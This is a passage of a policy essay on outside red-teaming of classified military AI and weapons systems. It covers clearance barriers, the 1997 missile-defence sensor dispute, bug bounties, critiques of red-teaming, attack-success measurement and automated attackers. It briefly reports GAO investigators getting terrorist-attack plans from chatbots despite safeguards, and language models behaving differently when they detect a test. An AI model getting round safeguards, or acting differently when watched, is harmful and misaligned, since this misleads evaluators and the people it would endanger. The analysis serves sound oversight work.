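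Secret work must also take place in approved rooms and on approved networks, and an organisation that stores secret material needs its own clearance. MITRE's *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2025) drew on evidence from 105 organisations, including 12 academic institutions. Agencies were often unwilling to sponsor a company or didn't know how, and approval times for secure rooms were unpredictable. For firms with foreign owners or investors, a further review commonly took 40 weeks or more. Most of the 105 organisations have to obey the rules and would like lighter ones, so the study is better evidence of the burden than of how much security is necessary. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the government, recommends that the government host more shared rooms for secret work. Small red teams would benefit more than most, because a group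 such as a university law clinic would not build its own secure room for a two-week test.

After a test, testers submit their findings for pre-publication review, and the government removes whatever it considers secret. Readers can't judge whether a deleted passage would have helped an enemy or embarrassed an official. Officials do misjudge what is secret. In 2006 GAO questioned the classification of 29 out of 111 Pentagon documents, according to FAS, a scientists' group that tracks government secrecy. The documents came from five offices, so the share may be different elsewhere. More recently, Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, quotes an October 2026 memo in which the Pentagon's deputy secretary blames outdated procedures for "incorrect classifications" that trap useful data.

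### What SABER's rules do to a team

SABER, DARPA's programme of attacks on a self-driving vehicle and a drone, illustrates the combined effect of these conditions. Suppose a university offers ten people: two engineers with Secret clearances, four American citizens without clearances, three permanent residents (including the team's ethicist), and a German lawyer on a work visa.

Only the two engineers could attend the exercises immediately, because DARPA requires attendees to have at least a Secret clearance. The four citizens could do unclassified research between exercises, and DARPA expected that a good amount of the work could be done that way. The permanent residents could help with some of this research, but they couldn't see controlled unclassified information or classified information. The German lawyer couldn't take part, since DARPA accepts foreign professors and students only if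 they are "U.S. persons", a category that includes permanent residents but not people on ordinary work visas. The university would therefore send two engineers to the range, without a lawyer or an ethicist.

A bidder suggested that a dispersed crowd of red-teamers could support a small cleared group, but DARPA replied that this would be difficult because the attacks would happen on site. The main contractor had to be able to store Secret data before the award. Another bidder warned that approval of a new secure room could take more than six months from the start of the programme. A subcontractor that had to wait that long would miss the vehicle experiments in months 1, 3 and 6.

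DARPA doesn't class SABER as "fundamental research", which universities can normally publish freely, so participants need DARPA's approval before they submit a paper. This is a reasonable way to protect a list of methods for blinding an American drone, but it lets the programme's sponsor decide what anyone else learns about it. DARPA could probably release some totals safely, such as how many attacks the team tried and how much more often the attacks succeeded with white-box access.

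Nationality restrictions can also exclude the people who know a system best. RUSI points out that the June 2026 order that cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models covered the company's own foreign employees.

### The missile-defence sensor dispute

The fullest public record of outsiders trying to check secret target-recognition software comes from American missile defence. In June 1997 the Pentagon flew an infrared sensor made by Boeing past a mock warhead and nine decoys in space. Software from a subcontractor, TRW, analysed the recorded signals afterwards, and the companies reported that it had picked out the warhead. TRW had fired an engineer, Nira Schwartz, in 1996 after she reported that a planned addition to the software didn't work. By the time of the test, she was suing the company for misleading the government.

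Criminal investigators at the Pentagon needed an expert opinion on Schwartz's claims. Nichols Research, a contractor that helped the Pentagon oversee Boeing, had tested the software, but the lead investigator doubted that the company could be objective. The missile-defence office then turned to the Phase One Engineering Team, an advisory group set up in 1988 with members from federally funded research centres. The group's director chose three centres, which supplied five scientists, including two from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. In January 1999 they reported that the software had weaknesses but was well designed and worked properly. Two months later the Justice Department decided not to join her lawsuit.

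GAO released two reports with the main title *Missile Defense* on the same day in 2002. One examines how independent the five scientists were. The missile-defence office had relied on general rules that require such research centres to be objective. Officials of the National Academy of Sciences and the American Physical Society told GAO that the scientists were "insiders" who were unlikely to be very critical, and that a fair panel would include both supporters and critics. The official who had ordered the review said he wanted people who already knew the subject and could finish quickly. The review was planned to take one or two months but took about eight. Justice Department officials told GAO that they had no reason to doubt the team's objectivity.

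GAO's technical finding was more serious than the complaint about insiders. The team had used signals that Boeing and TRW had already processed, about a third of those collected. It used 200 of TRW's 1,000 simulations to work out how the warhead and decoys should appear to the sensor. GAO concluded that the team had neither proved nor disproved the companies' claim, and five outsiders with the same data would have had the same problem.

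GAO couldn't settle the question either, because it lacked the engineers and computers to repeat the analysis. In its companion report, GAO concluded that nobody had independently verified the companies' claims. It did find that the sensor had failed to cool properly and that false alarms had exceeded Boeing's limit by more than 200 to 1. The companies had disclosed these problems to the missile-defence office, but had also called the sensor's performance "excellent".

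### How a university's inquiry stalled

In May 2000 Theodore Postol, an MIT professor of science and security policy, wrote to the White House alleging that the companies had misrepresented the flight. He relied partly on a draft of the scientists' report from which a Pentagon investigator had tried and failed to remove the classified information. The missile-defence office then classified parts of Postol's letter. The classification followed the rules, according to GAO's *DOD Officials Acted in Accordance With Executive Order for Addressing Security Classification* (2001). Postol held a security clearance, but when security officials brought a classified letter about the problem to his office, he refused to read it because he believed doing so would prevent him from criticising the system in public.

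Postol took his complaint about the scientists' report to MIT in 2001. Edward Crawley, an MIT professor with a clearance, read the secret documents and recommended a full investigation of six open questions. MIT proposed outside investigators who all had the right clearances. In May 2003 the Missile Defense Agency refused to let them see anything secret, saying their work wasn't "essential". The investigators therefore met the first condition for access, a clearance, but the agency responsible for the disputed programme decided that they didn't meet the second. The agency later also classified Crawley's report.

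The impasse lasted 33 months. Canizares and colleagues, a committee that MIT appointed to explain the delay, concluded that Schwartz's lawsuits had contributed to it, along with secrecy. The Pentagon had used the state secrets privilege to keep some of the same documents out of those lawsuits, and it argued that it couldn't show MIT's investigators what it had refused to show a court. A red team could face the same argument if the families of people killed in a mistaken strike went to court. The committee was judging its own university, but it didn't blame only the Pentagon. It estimated that the stages before the impasse had also taken 8 to 14 months longer than they would have in a simpler case.

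In 2006 the Pentagon finally assigned the investigation to Brendan Godfrey, who ran the Air Force's scientific research office, with Norman Augustine, a retired aerospace executive, as adviser. They interviewed nearly 50 people. Godfrey (2007), in *Investigation of Alleged Research Misconduct by Lincoln Laboratory Members*, found no misconduct. He thought the scientists should have mentioned the sensor's problems, but he accepted that they had written for about ten readers, who already knew about them. He also judged that claims about the software's success in the flight were too broad and that the data didn't fully support them.

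Access to the secret data changed one answer. Postol had argued that the scientists could not have found a dominant frequency in the signals because there was none. Godfrey's review found one, though it was hard to see in the charts that Postol apparently had. An outsider who sees only censored documents can therefore make mistakes that he has no way to discover.

The investigation didn't end the argument about independence. Augustine disclosed that he had worked with several of the organisations involved, and said that almost any expert in a field with a single customer would have such ties. A reply in The Tech (2008), MIT's student newspaper, objected that managers at Lincoln Laboratory had been heavily involved in the original review. The investigation's findings also came too late to help anyone choose a sensor, because the Pentagon had stopped paying for Boeing's interceptor, and with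 it TRW's software, in mid-2000.

### Cleared outsiders in courts and surveillance

Other parts of government routinely give outsiders access to secret material. In Britain, special advocates are security-cleared barristers who represent people in hearings those people may not attend, for example when the government wants to deport someone on secret evidence. Parliament created the role in 1997, and a law officer of the government appoints the advocates. Once they have seen the secret evidence, they generally can't discuss the case with the person they represent unless the court allows it.

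In 2005 a House of Commons committee found that special advocates couldn't call witnesses and lacked the support of an ordinary legal team. In 2011 most special advocates told the government that closed hearings were inherently unfair. Special advocates can expose weak evidence, but they often can't learn an innocent explanation that only their client knows. A cleared red-teamer has a similar problem, because someone who has seen a secret picture of a suspicious lorry can't show it to a farmer and ask what the load is.

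The US surveillance court, which approves secret wiretaps in national-security cases, normally hears only the government. Since 2015 it has had to appoint a cleared outside adviser when a case raises a new or important legal question, unless it finds the appointment inappropriate. The judges choose the adviser, who can't appeal. No adviser took part when the FBI applied for warrants against Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found at least 17 significant errors and omissions in those applications. Most were factual, in a kind of case the court treated as routine. A red team that came in only when the military thought a question was new would miss similar mistakes, so it should be able to pick some ordinary cases at random to review.

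The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has more freedom. Its five members can read secret records at many agencies and publish unclassified reports. In 2014 a majority found that the bulk collection of Americans' telephone records had no adequate legal basis. The board also could not identify any case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Readers could check the legal reasoning, though not the case files. But in January 2025 the Trump administration removed the board's three Democratic members, which left it with too few to issue such reports. Like the Pentagon's test office, the board depended on politicians who could remove its people.

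### Four ways in

A military that wants outside testers could clear a few individuals, keep a standing panel, divide a team between open and secret work, or let the team test a surrogate in place of the real system.

| Way in | What it reveals | What it hides | How a sceptic could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing individual outsiders | The real system, to a few people with no stake in it | Nearly all the evidence, from everyone else | Read the questions published beforehand, and ask for another cleared outsider to repeat part of the work |
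| Standing cleared panel | The real system, to people who know the field | The evidence, and any assumptions the members share | Examine members' interests, their written task and a list of what they left out |
| Divided team | Methods and general results in public, details in secret | Which faults would help an enemy most | Compare the number of findings in the secret and public reports |
| Surrogate system | Everything about the stand-in | Where the real system behaves differently | Rerun the tests, and ask cleared testers to repeat a sample on the real system |

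Clearing individual reviewers works best when there is one difficult question to answer. It is slow because the right person needs expertise, a clearance and no ties to the programme. MIT approached more than one professor before Crawley agreed, and he worked alone for about nine months but could not resolve the matter. Both Godfrey and Canizares et al. recommend more than one reviewer for complicated cases.

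A buyer could prevent a refusal like the one in 2003 by requiring the outside test in the drone's contract. The testers' work would then clearly be essential to fulfilling the contract. The Pentagon could still deny them access, but a senior official from outside the programme should have to give the reasons in writing.

A standing panel can start sooner, because its members already have clearances and secure rooms, and it can compare one system with another. But its members also get used to the programme and its people. Fixed terms and a few known critics would help the panel stay independent. So would letting it write its own task, since Godfrey suspected that the missile-defence office had defined the 1998 review too narrowly. The most useful lesson from GAO's findings is that a panel testing the drone should start from the camera's raw images, not from a set that the maker has selected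 and cleaned.

SABER's rules already leave some room to divide the work between members with and without clearance. Foreign and uncleared members could design camouflage using public photographs of lorries, and cleared members could try it on the real drone. The team would then need to write two reports, one classified and one public. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2004) is the public version of a classified report that GAO had finished eight months earlier. According to Secrecy News' *Reports on Missile Defense Tests Mandated* (2002), the Senate moved to require reports in both forms on every missile-defence flight test after the Pentagon decided to classify information about future tests.

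Governments can classify information that is already public. In 2001 a congressional committee released a report criticising missile-defence testing, written by a former head of the Pentagon's test office. By March 2004 the Pentagon had classified the report's 50 recommendations, according to the Committee on Government Reform's *National Missile Defense*. Harmless facts can also become sensitive when combined, as the defence analyst Josh Wallin told Lawrence. The open group should therefore agree with security officials in advance on which subjects to avoid.

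A cleared member whom the open group trusts should read both reports and confirm that the public one isn't misleading. The team could also publish a hash of the secret report, a short code calculated from the text and a random key. The code reveals nothing about the contents, but if the report and key are later released, anyone can recalculate it to check whether the text has changed.

Testing a surrogate instead of the classified system lets people of any nationality take part and lets critics repeat every test. DARPA told SABER's bidders that it might supply a surrogate but that they should be ready to use their own. A surrogate can, however, have faults that the real system lacks. In the 1997 flight, the sensor flew on a heavy launch vehicle instead of the nimble interceptor it was designed for. GAO found that the vehicle turned so slowly that software meant to remove background noise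 sometimes deleted the whole signal.

Tests that use simulated attacks can be too easy. Nichols Research ran TRW's software on 48 simulated attacks, and the software met the requirement in 45 of them. But Nichols had given it nearly perfect knowledge of how each warhead and decoy would look, and the simulated decoys were simpler than those in the real flight.

Testers can measure how far to trust a surrogate. If the open group tried 40 attacks on it, cleared colleagues could repeat ten, chosen at random, on the real drone. Even if all ten gave the same result, the group could be 95 per cent confident only that no more than about a quarter of its 40 attacks would turn out differently, so every attack that could lead to a civilian's death would be worth repeating.

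A divided team with a surrogate is probably the best choice for the drone, because it would keep the lawyer and ethicist involved while only two or three people would need to see secrets. It wouldn't work as well for Maven, where many of the likely faults are in secret data, such as old building records, that no surrogate would contain. Cleared outsiders would have to examine the real records.

### Whether every tester is a leak

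Security officials can rightly object that every extra person who knows a secret may reveal it, through carelessness, bribery or conviction. The size of the added risk depends on how many people know already. Suppose 500 people have access to the drone's secrets and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking them in a given year. The chance of at least one leak is then 4.9 per cent. Adding ten equally reliable testers would raise it to 5.0 per cent, and adding ten who are each ten times as likely to leak would raise it to 5.8 per cent. These rates are invented, since nobody publishes real ones. The calculation also ignores that testers know more damaging things than most people with access, such as the tarpaulin fault.

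The missile-defence dispute offers some support for both sides. The secrets in Postol's letter first got out because a Pentagon investigator censored documents badly, not because of an outside reviewer. But MIT didn't keep track of copies of Crawley's draft, and some information from the inquiry reached the newspapers, according to Godfrey. Two of the largest recent American leaks came from Edward Snowden, a contractor, and Jack Teixeira, an airman, who both had wide access to secret networks. That is weak evidence that outside testers are safer, since there have been so few of them.

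The objection is a good reason to limit what each tester sees. The person who attacks the camera doesn't need the target list, and the full report can stay in one room with a record of everyone who reads it. But it doesn't justify excluding outside testers, because some faults are not really secret. An enemy that watches which lorries the artillery hits could work out the tarpaulin fault without stealing any documents. Once engineers have fixed the fault, a leaked description of it is much less useful to an enemy.

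## How well outside red teams find faults

Admitting outsiders to a secret programme costs money and adds some risk, so a military needs to know what it gets in return. Here, an outside red team counts as effective if it finds real faults that the developer's and the military's own testers missed.

### What a fair comparison would require

Suppose a drone's maker and an outside team both attack the drone's classifier. The maker first gives a neutral third party a sealed list of the faults it already knows, so that it can't later claim to have known about a fault that the outside team found. Both teams get the same version of the classifier, the same access and the same number of hours. Judges who don't know which team wrote which report then throw out the faults they can't reproduce, merge duplicates and rate how much harm each remaining fault could do.

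If the maker's team has found 30 real faults and the outsiders find 20, of which 8 were already on the maker's list, the outsiders have added 12. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many faults exist. The maker had found 8 of the outsiders' 20, or 40 per cent. If it had found the same share of all the faults, there would be 75 in total, with 33 still undiscovered. Ecologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the obvious faults first, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

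If an outside red team found 12 faults that the maker had missed, that wouldn't prove its independence helped. Any new group would probably find something, and a second team of the maker's own engineers might have found 10. The fairest trial would therefore compare an outside team with a new team from the maker. No armed force appears to have published such a trial for an AI system.

A contest at the hacker conference DEF CON used something like the sealed list. According to CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, the organisers asked for flaws in a language model that weren't already covered by its model card, a summary of what the model is supposed to do. A military could copy this rule cheaply by paying only for faults missing from the vendor's own test report.

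### The medical chatbot pilot

Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises public tests of AI, ran the CAIRT pilot in military medicine for the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. More than 200 people tried using three popular models to summarise clinical notes and give medical advice. They produced over 800 findings of potential vulnerabilities and biases, according to the official announcement, reprinted in OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*.

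Participants invented patients instead of using real records, and the organisers hid the models' identities to prevent bias. The Pentagon still wouldn't name the models afterwards. It disclosed little about the findings except that they included demographic biases, according to DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare* (2025).

Some reports called the participants external. The organiser was external, but the clinicians and analysts came from the Defense Health Agency, the military's medical university and the armed services. Defense One's *800-plus 'potential vulnerabilities and biases' may afflict AI-infused medical services* more accurately describes them as a Defense Department red team. They were independent of the models' developers but not of the health system that might use the chatbots, and that system's agency helped run the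 exercise. Their experience was still valuable, since a military nurse knows which mistakes in a patient's notes are dangerous.

The 800 findings come to about four per participant, but they could be 800 different faults or 40 faults that people reported 20 times each. In the Pentagon's first contest for hackers, described below, 138 of 1,189 reports were valid and unique. At that rate, about 93 of the 800 findings would be valid and unique. The CAIRT organisers may have removed duplicates before they counted, but the announcement doesn't mention it.

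The total also gives a clumsy sentence the same weight as a missing penicillin allergy. The pilot had no control group, so nobody can tell whether the vendors' testers would have found the same problems. It would also have been useful to compare the AI summaries with ones clinicians wrote without AI. If clinicians left out allergies just as often, the finding would be a reason to improve record-keeping, but not necessarily to reject the model.

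An earlier Pentagon exercise had more independent participants. Anyone could enter, according to *CDAO Launches First DoD AI Bias Bounty* (2024). The exercise ran from 29 January to 27 February 2024 and offered rewards for finding bias in language models, beginning with open-source chatbots, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon’s new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024). The CAIRT announcement describes a bounty exercise from spring 2024, probably this one or its planned successor, as "valuable" but doesn't give the number of faults found.

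### Hackers, websites and a fighter jet

Better figures exist for ordinary software. In a bug bounty, an organisation invites people to attack its systems and pays for each new, valid fault. The Pentagon's first bug bounty, Hack the Pentagon, ran from 18 April to 12 May 2016 and covered five public websites. The Department of Defense's *"Hack the Pentagon" Fact Sheet* (2016) gives 1,410 participants and 1,189 reports, the first of which arrived after 13 minutes. The programme cost $150,000, about half of which went to the hackers.

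Hack the Pentagon is the clearest military case of outsiders finding faults that earlier official testing had missed. They found 138 valid faults, at a cost of just under $1,100 each. Earlier penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a system, had found none of them, according to the U.S. Digital Service's *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites*.

The result is weaker evidence that the testers succeeded because they were outsiders, since about 250 people sent in at least one report, probably many more than had worked on any of the earlier tests. The Pentagon also claimed that a comparable audit by an outside firm would have cost more than $1 million, but this was its own estimate rather than a firm's bid.

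Later programmes found faults at a similar price. In 20 days in August 2018, hackers reported over 150 unique, valid faults to the Marine Corps and received over $150,000 (U.S. Marine Corps, *Hack the Marine Corps Bug Bounty Challenge Results Released*, 2018). The Pentagon has also accepted unpaid reports year-round since November 2016, and had processed 50,000 by early 2024, according to its Cyber Crime Center. A similar scheme for defence contractors' public websites received 231 reports in 2025, of which 128, or 55 per cent, were actionable (DoD Cyber Crime Center, *Defense Industrial Base Vulnerability Disclosure Program (DIB-VDP)*, 2026). In 2016, 12 per cent of reports were "valid and unique", which may be a harder standard to meet than "actionable".

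These programmes mostly concern systems that anyone on the internet can already reach. The F-15 test of August 2019 came closer to a weapon. During DEF CON in Las Vegas, seven vetted hackers spent two days attacking a data station that collects video and sensor readings from the fighter jet in flight. Marks (2019) reported in *Hackers just found serious vulnerabilities in a U.S. military fighter jet* that the team found enough weaknesses to shut the station down completely. Public accounts describe a "mother lode" of faults but give neither their number nor the cost.

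The same hackers had run similar tests the previous November, and in Las Vegas they found some faults that the Air Force had tried and failed to fix since those tests. But they worked on a station removed from the aircraft, and nobody knew whether the attack would succeed in flight (Pawlyk, 2019, *Hackers Find Serious Vulnerabilities in an F-15 Fighter Jet System*).

The case is most useful for explaining why insiders had missed the faults. Pomerleau (2019), in *How hackers breached an Air Force system*, reported the account of Will Roper, then the Air Force's head of acquisition. The hackers got in through ports and functions that suppliers had left switched on. The Air Force hadn't told companies to design these features, and the main contractors didn't know about them. Testers who work from a list of requirements will tend to miss features that aren't on it.

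### From software bugs to AI behaviour

One successful attack is enough to show that a port is open, because it will be open on every attempt. But a language model may leave an allergy out of one summary and include it in the next nine, so the buyer also needs to know how often the omission happens.

Duplicate findings are also harder to recognise in AI models than in conventional software. Two hackers who enter through the same port have found the same bug. But if two clinicians get a model to overlook an allergy, one with a very long note and the other with an unusual abbreviation, they may have found one fault or two. The answer may depend on whether a single change to the model would fix both failures.

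Software testers also have a standard way to score severity. In the Pentagon's reporting programme, system owners get 7 days to deal with a critical fault, 21 for a medium one and 60 for a low one, according to AFCEA, a military communications association. Testers have no equally settled scale for scoring a fault such as a planning tool recommending slightly riskier routes to reservists than to regular troops. An ethicist or lawyer could help write one before the test, which would prevent arguments about each result.

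Paying for each finding may work less well for AI because it rewards quick, easy attacks. Paying a hundred dollars for each biased answer would probably bring in hundreds of biased answers and very few investigations of why an operator ignores a warning. A military could instead pay for the first clear explanation of a fault, or offer a much larger reward for finding a fault that could kill someone.

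The F-15 test seems a better model for testing a drone or targeting system than testing by a large crowd. Seven vetted computer-security specialists returned after an earlier round, tested the real equipment and looked for features that the requirements had left out. But such specialists may be no better than the maker at anticipating ordinary civilian behaviour, such as how a farmer loads a lorry.

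### The charge of theatre

The best-known critique of AI red-teaming, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), examined six exercises, five by AI companies and one at DEF CON. It found little agreement on what red-teaming is for, who should do it or when it has succeeded. Some organisations ran a single round, while others used early results to plan further tests. Some looked for a specific danger, such as a risk to national security, and others more generally for "harmful" behaviour.

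The choice of testers influenced what they found. Crowds working under time limits often repeated attacks that had already worked and left more difficult risks untested. Hand-picked experts had more time and tested in more depth, but they focused on the risks they considered important. Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and one of these released all 38,961 of its attacks.

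Feffer and colleagues conclude that offering red-teaming as an answer to every possible risk "verges on security theater". They don't claim that red-teaming is useless, and they accept that companies may do better work in private. They propose a list of questions for organisers, including what level of risk is acceptable, whether others could reproduce the exercise, and who has to act on the results. The public account of CAIRT leaves most of these questions unanswered. Majumdar and colleagues repeat the worry that red-teaming may be more for show than for protection.

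Organisers of public exercises have replied that more outsiders are needed. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* argues that in-house teams miss faults because they know too much about what they are testing, use the developer's own categories of harm and are often too alike. It describes three public exercises in 2024, one of which enrolled 457 US residents to attack a meal planner, a travel adviser and a film guide. The 30 highest scorers then formed the pool for a second exercise, on office software. Using an open contest to select a smaller team is a sensible way to deal with uneven skill.

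The reply gives good reason to expect outsiders to find different faults, but it doesn't count the faults they find or compare outsiders with an in-house team. Several of its authors work for Humane Intelligence, which helped to run the exercises and also ran CAIRT.

Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, defend red-teaming but, like Majumdar and colleagues, want it to cover more. They interviewed 26 people and observed three public events, and concluded that testers spend too much effort typing prompts into finished systems. They want testers to examine the organisation that built the system and the conditions in which people use it as well. For the drone, testers would not only find that the classifier misidentifies covered farm lorries but also ask why nobody photographed them. Roper's discovery about suppliers was of this kind, because the hackers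 had exposed a weakness in how the Air Force wrote its contracts.

A third response is that the military should do the testing itself. The Federation of American Scientists' memo *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* argues that outside vendors are unlikely to match the Pentagon's knowledge of its missions, its classified threats and the unusual cases that soldiers meet. A mixed team would answer much of this objection. The memo would give the job to the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, which the Pentagon created to speed up AI delivery, so the testers would have a reason to want the system to pass. The F-15's engineers missed the open ports even though they knew the mission far better than the seven hackers did.

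Outsiders still get past defences that developers have had years to improve. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) reports that in November 2026, GAO investigators used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to develop detailed plans for terrorist attacks despite the models' safeguards. Neither the developers nor the Pentagon controlled the test. But the developers may already have known that their safeguards were imperfect, so it isn't clear that GAO found something insiders had missed.

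### When two success rates are comparable

To show that one red team is better than another, people will probably compare their attack success rates, the share of attacks that worked. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that such comparisons can easily go wrong. They are valid only if both rates measure the same thing and the people or software judging the attacks measure it accurately.

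In one published comparison, one method of attack scored 89 per cent and another 31 per cent. The first method produced 392 responses to each harmful request and used software to pick the most promising one, while the second produced a single response. An attack with a 1 per cent chance of working each time has about a 98 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) of working at least once in 392 attempts. The higher score may therefore be due to little more than the extra attempts.

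The same mistake could make an outside red team look more skilful than it is. Suppose each attempt to get a bad answer from a planning tool has a 5 per cent chance of working. Insiders who try 100 questions once each will get about 5 bad answers. Equally skilled outsiders who try each question 20 times will get at least one bad answer to about 64 of them.

Errors in judging can also create a difference where none exists. Call the true success rate *a*. The judge recognises a share *t* of the real successes and wrongly counts a share *f* of the failures as successes. On average, the measured rate will be:

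measured rate = *t* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*)

Suppose half the attacks on each of two models succeed, and the judge is right 80 per cent of the time on both. On the first model, the judge marks 90 per cent of the successful attacks and 30 per cent of the failed ones as successes, so the measured success rate is 60 per cent. On the second, it marks 76 per cent of the successful attacks and 16 per cent of the failed ones as successes, so the measured rate is 46 per cent. A buyer would wrongly conclude that the second model was safer. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend checking the judge's errors separately for each model and each method of attack.

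They also found that many supposedly harmful test questions weren't harmful. In one widely used set, answering would clearly break the developer's rules for only 1 of 10 questions about political activities, while 7 were borderline and 2 were plainly allowed. A military test could have the same flaw if it counted every mention of a weapon as a failure.

None of this matters if the red team claims only that a fault exists. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red-teaming an "existence proof" and exempt it from most of their criticism.

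### People against automated attackers

Software can now produce and try attacks by itself, which raises the question of whether a military needs human outsiders. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) uses the largest published data set, which covers 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users to break 30 protected language-model systems on a public training site. Users who automated at least some of their attempts at a challenge solved it 69.5 per cent of the time, compared with 47.6 per cent for those who worked by hand.

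However, the users chose their own method, so those who wrote attack software may have been more skilled or more determined. The sorting rules may also have widened the gap. Mulla and colleagues initially classed any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated and any session with 10 or fewer as manual, which put many people who soon gave up in the manual group. The researchers also work for Dreadnode, the security company that runs the site. People who succeeded by hand were often about five times faster, particularly on puzzles that called for an unusual idea.

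*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) explains why it is hard to compare human and automated attackers fairly. Human entrants range from experts to beginners, so their average is a poor guide to what the best could do. Software can also make thousands of attempts for the price of one hour of an expert's time, so people look better when results are compared per attempt, and software looks better when they are compared per hour. A military would do better to compare how many serious faults each finds for the same budget.

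Newer automated systems have raised the standard for human testers. The attacker in *GPT-Red* (2026), which learned by repeatedly attacking other models, beat human red-teamers by a wide margin on a set of tests in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. According to a footnote in the paper, this result doesn't mean the system is better than people in general.

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) suggests that practice may help red teams far more with familiar kinds of problem than with new ones. Its trained attacker succeeded 85 per cent of the time on the kinds of goal it had practised, compared with 34 per cent for an untrained version. On unfamiliar kinds of goal, it succeeded 29 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent without training. The model being trained was small by current standards, and a larger one might adapt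 better.

A developer can run an automated attacker every night, so an outside team that spends its two weeks varying familiar prompts will probably add little. The team should choose goals that the developer hasn't thought of, then use software to search for ways to reach them. For example, the software could try the ceasefire notice described earlier in a thousand wordings and places.

These studies all concern language models and text. On a test range, somebody has to paint and park each lorry, so automation can't make thousands of attempts unless the team has a good simulator. Human judgement about which few lorries to try is therefore more valuable there.

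### Clean results

As in Chupilkin's war scenarios, some language models behave differently when they detect a test, and the size and direction of the change vary between models, according to research cited in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). This makes a clean red-team result weaker evidence of good behaviour in ordinary use, though any fault the team finds is still real. Suppose a model completes 300 runs without a failure but recognises half of them as tests. Only the other 150 would clearly apply to ordinary use, so the upper limit on the failure rate would rise from about 1 to about 2 per cent. Testers usually won't know how many runs the model recognised, so they can't make even this correction with confidence.

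One outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). For a military buyer, that refusal would be more useful than a pass that the evaluator didn't trust.

### Which claims have military support

The best-supported claim is that outside hackers find real faults in military software after official testers have checked it. Hack the Pentagon shows this for public websites, with a known cost and number of valid faults. The F-15 test shows the same for one piece of aircraft equipment, though with much less public detail, and neither case involved AI.

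CAIRT suggests that military clinicians can quickly find many possible problems with medical chatbots, but it can't show how many of those problems were serious or new. Its participants worked in the military health system, so it also can't show how well outsiders find problems.

There is no comparable public evidence for targeting systems or autonomous weapons. SABER may show whether better tools make a red team more effective, but it has no matched inside team for comparison. There are good arguments that ethicists and lawyers find dangerous faults that engineers miss, but no published military trial has tested this claim.

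The Pentagon could improve the evidence without running another exercise, because it already holds the 800 CAIRT findings. Two or three clinicians could merge the duplicates and grade the severity of the rest, and the vendors could mark which faults they already knew about. The Pentagon could then publish how many distinct faults were found, how many were severe and how many the vendors already knew about, without naming any model.

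## Whether findings change the system

A red team's report makes patients or civilians safer only if somebody acts on it. Even if the Pentagon sorted and graded all 800 CAIRT findings, the chatbots might keep missing penicillin allergies.

### Token red-teaming

Token red-teaming is testing that makes a system more credible but could not have stopped or changed it. Even if the testers are skilled and honest and find real faults, the test is token if the system would have reached the front on the same day and in the same form whatever they found.

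Red-teaming that cannot stop a system from being fielded can do harm, because buyers and legislators take "independently red-teamed" as a sign that a system is safer. Suppose 40 out of 100 systems have a fault that could kill civilians. A red team with the power to block systems passes 54 of the 60 safe ones and 12 of the 40 dangerous ones, so about 18 per cent of the systems that pass are dangerous. If the military fields all 100 regardless and describes each one as red-teamed, 40 per cent of the systems with that label are dangerous, the same share as before testing, so the label is no evidence of safety.

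A military can check before the test starts whether the findings could change the system. For example, the general who wants a reconnaissance drone would write down which results would ground it, which would restrict where it flies, and which would send it back for repair. If the general can't think of any, the test is only a formality.

### A say over scope

US Joint Forces Command ran Millennium Challenge 2002, a $250 million wargame, to try out new ideas about fast, networked war. It involved about 13,500 people and combined computer simulation with live troops. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the red side, which represented a hostile state in the Persian Gulf. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that the Americans couldn't intercept them, then attacked first with missiles and small boats, sinking at least 16 American ships in the simulation.

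The organisers refloated the ships and continued the exercise. They then told the red side to expose its air-defence radars to attack and not to shoot at some American troop aircraft. Van Riper gave up his command in protest.

Peter Pace, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, offered a reasonable defence for refloating the ships, which was that the remaining 13 days would otherwise be wasted. But this didn't justify deciding how the game would end, and the command's own final report described the red side's free play as "constrained to the point where the end state was scripted". A scripted victory was no evidence that the new ideas worked. Van Riper had retired and had no career to protect, but this didn't help, because the sponsor could rewrite the rules during the game.

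Most limits on scope are less dramatic. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, a 2018 review of the Pentagon's own security tests, describes a team that had only 41 hours with a weapon because outside events cut the test short. Another team could not attack a contractor's corporate networks, although the weapon relied on them, and a third could not use classified networks. Such limits had practical reasons, but an enemy would not be bound by them. GAO concluded that the Pentagon probably did not know the full extent of its weapons' weaknesses.

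An outside team should be able to choose some of its own targets and list in its report everything the owner put off limits. It doesn't need unlimited scope, and someone on the range must be able to stop the test. GAO mentions one test that had to stop for safety reasons after the team had only scanned the system. If the sponsor changes the rules during a test, a named person should sign the change and give the reason.

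### Testing before the decision to field

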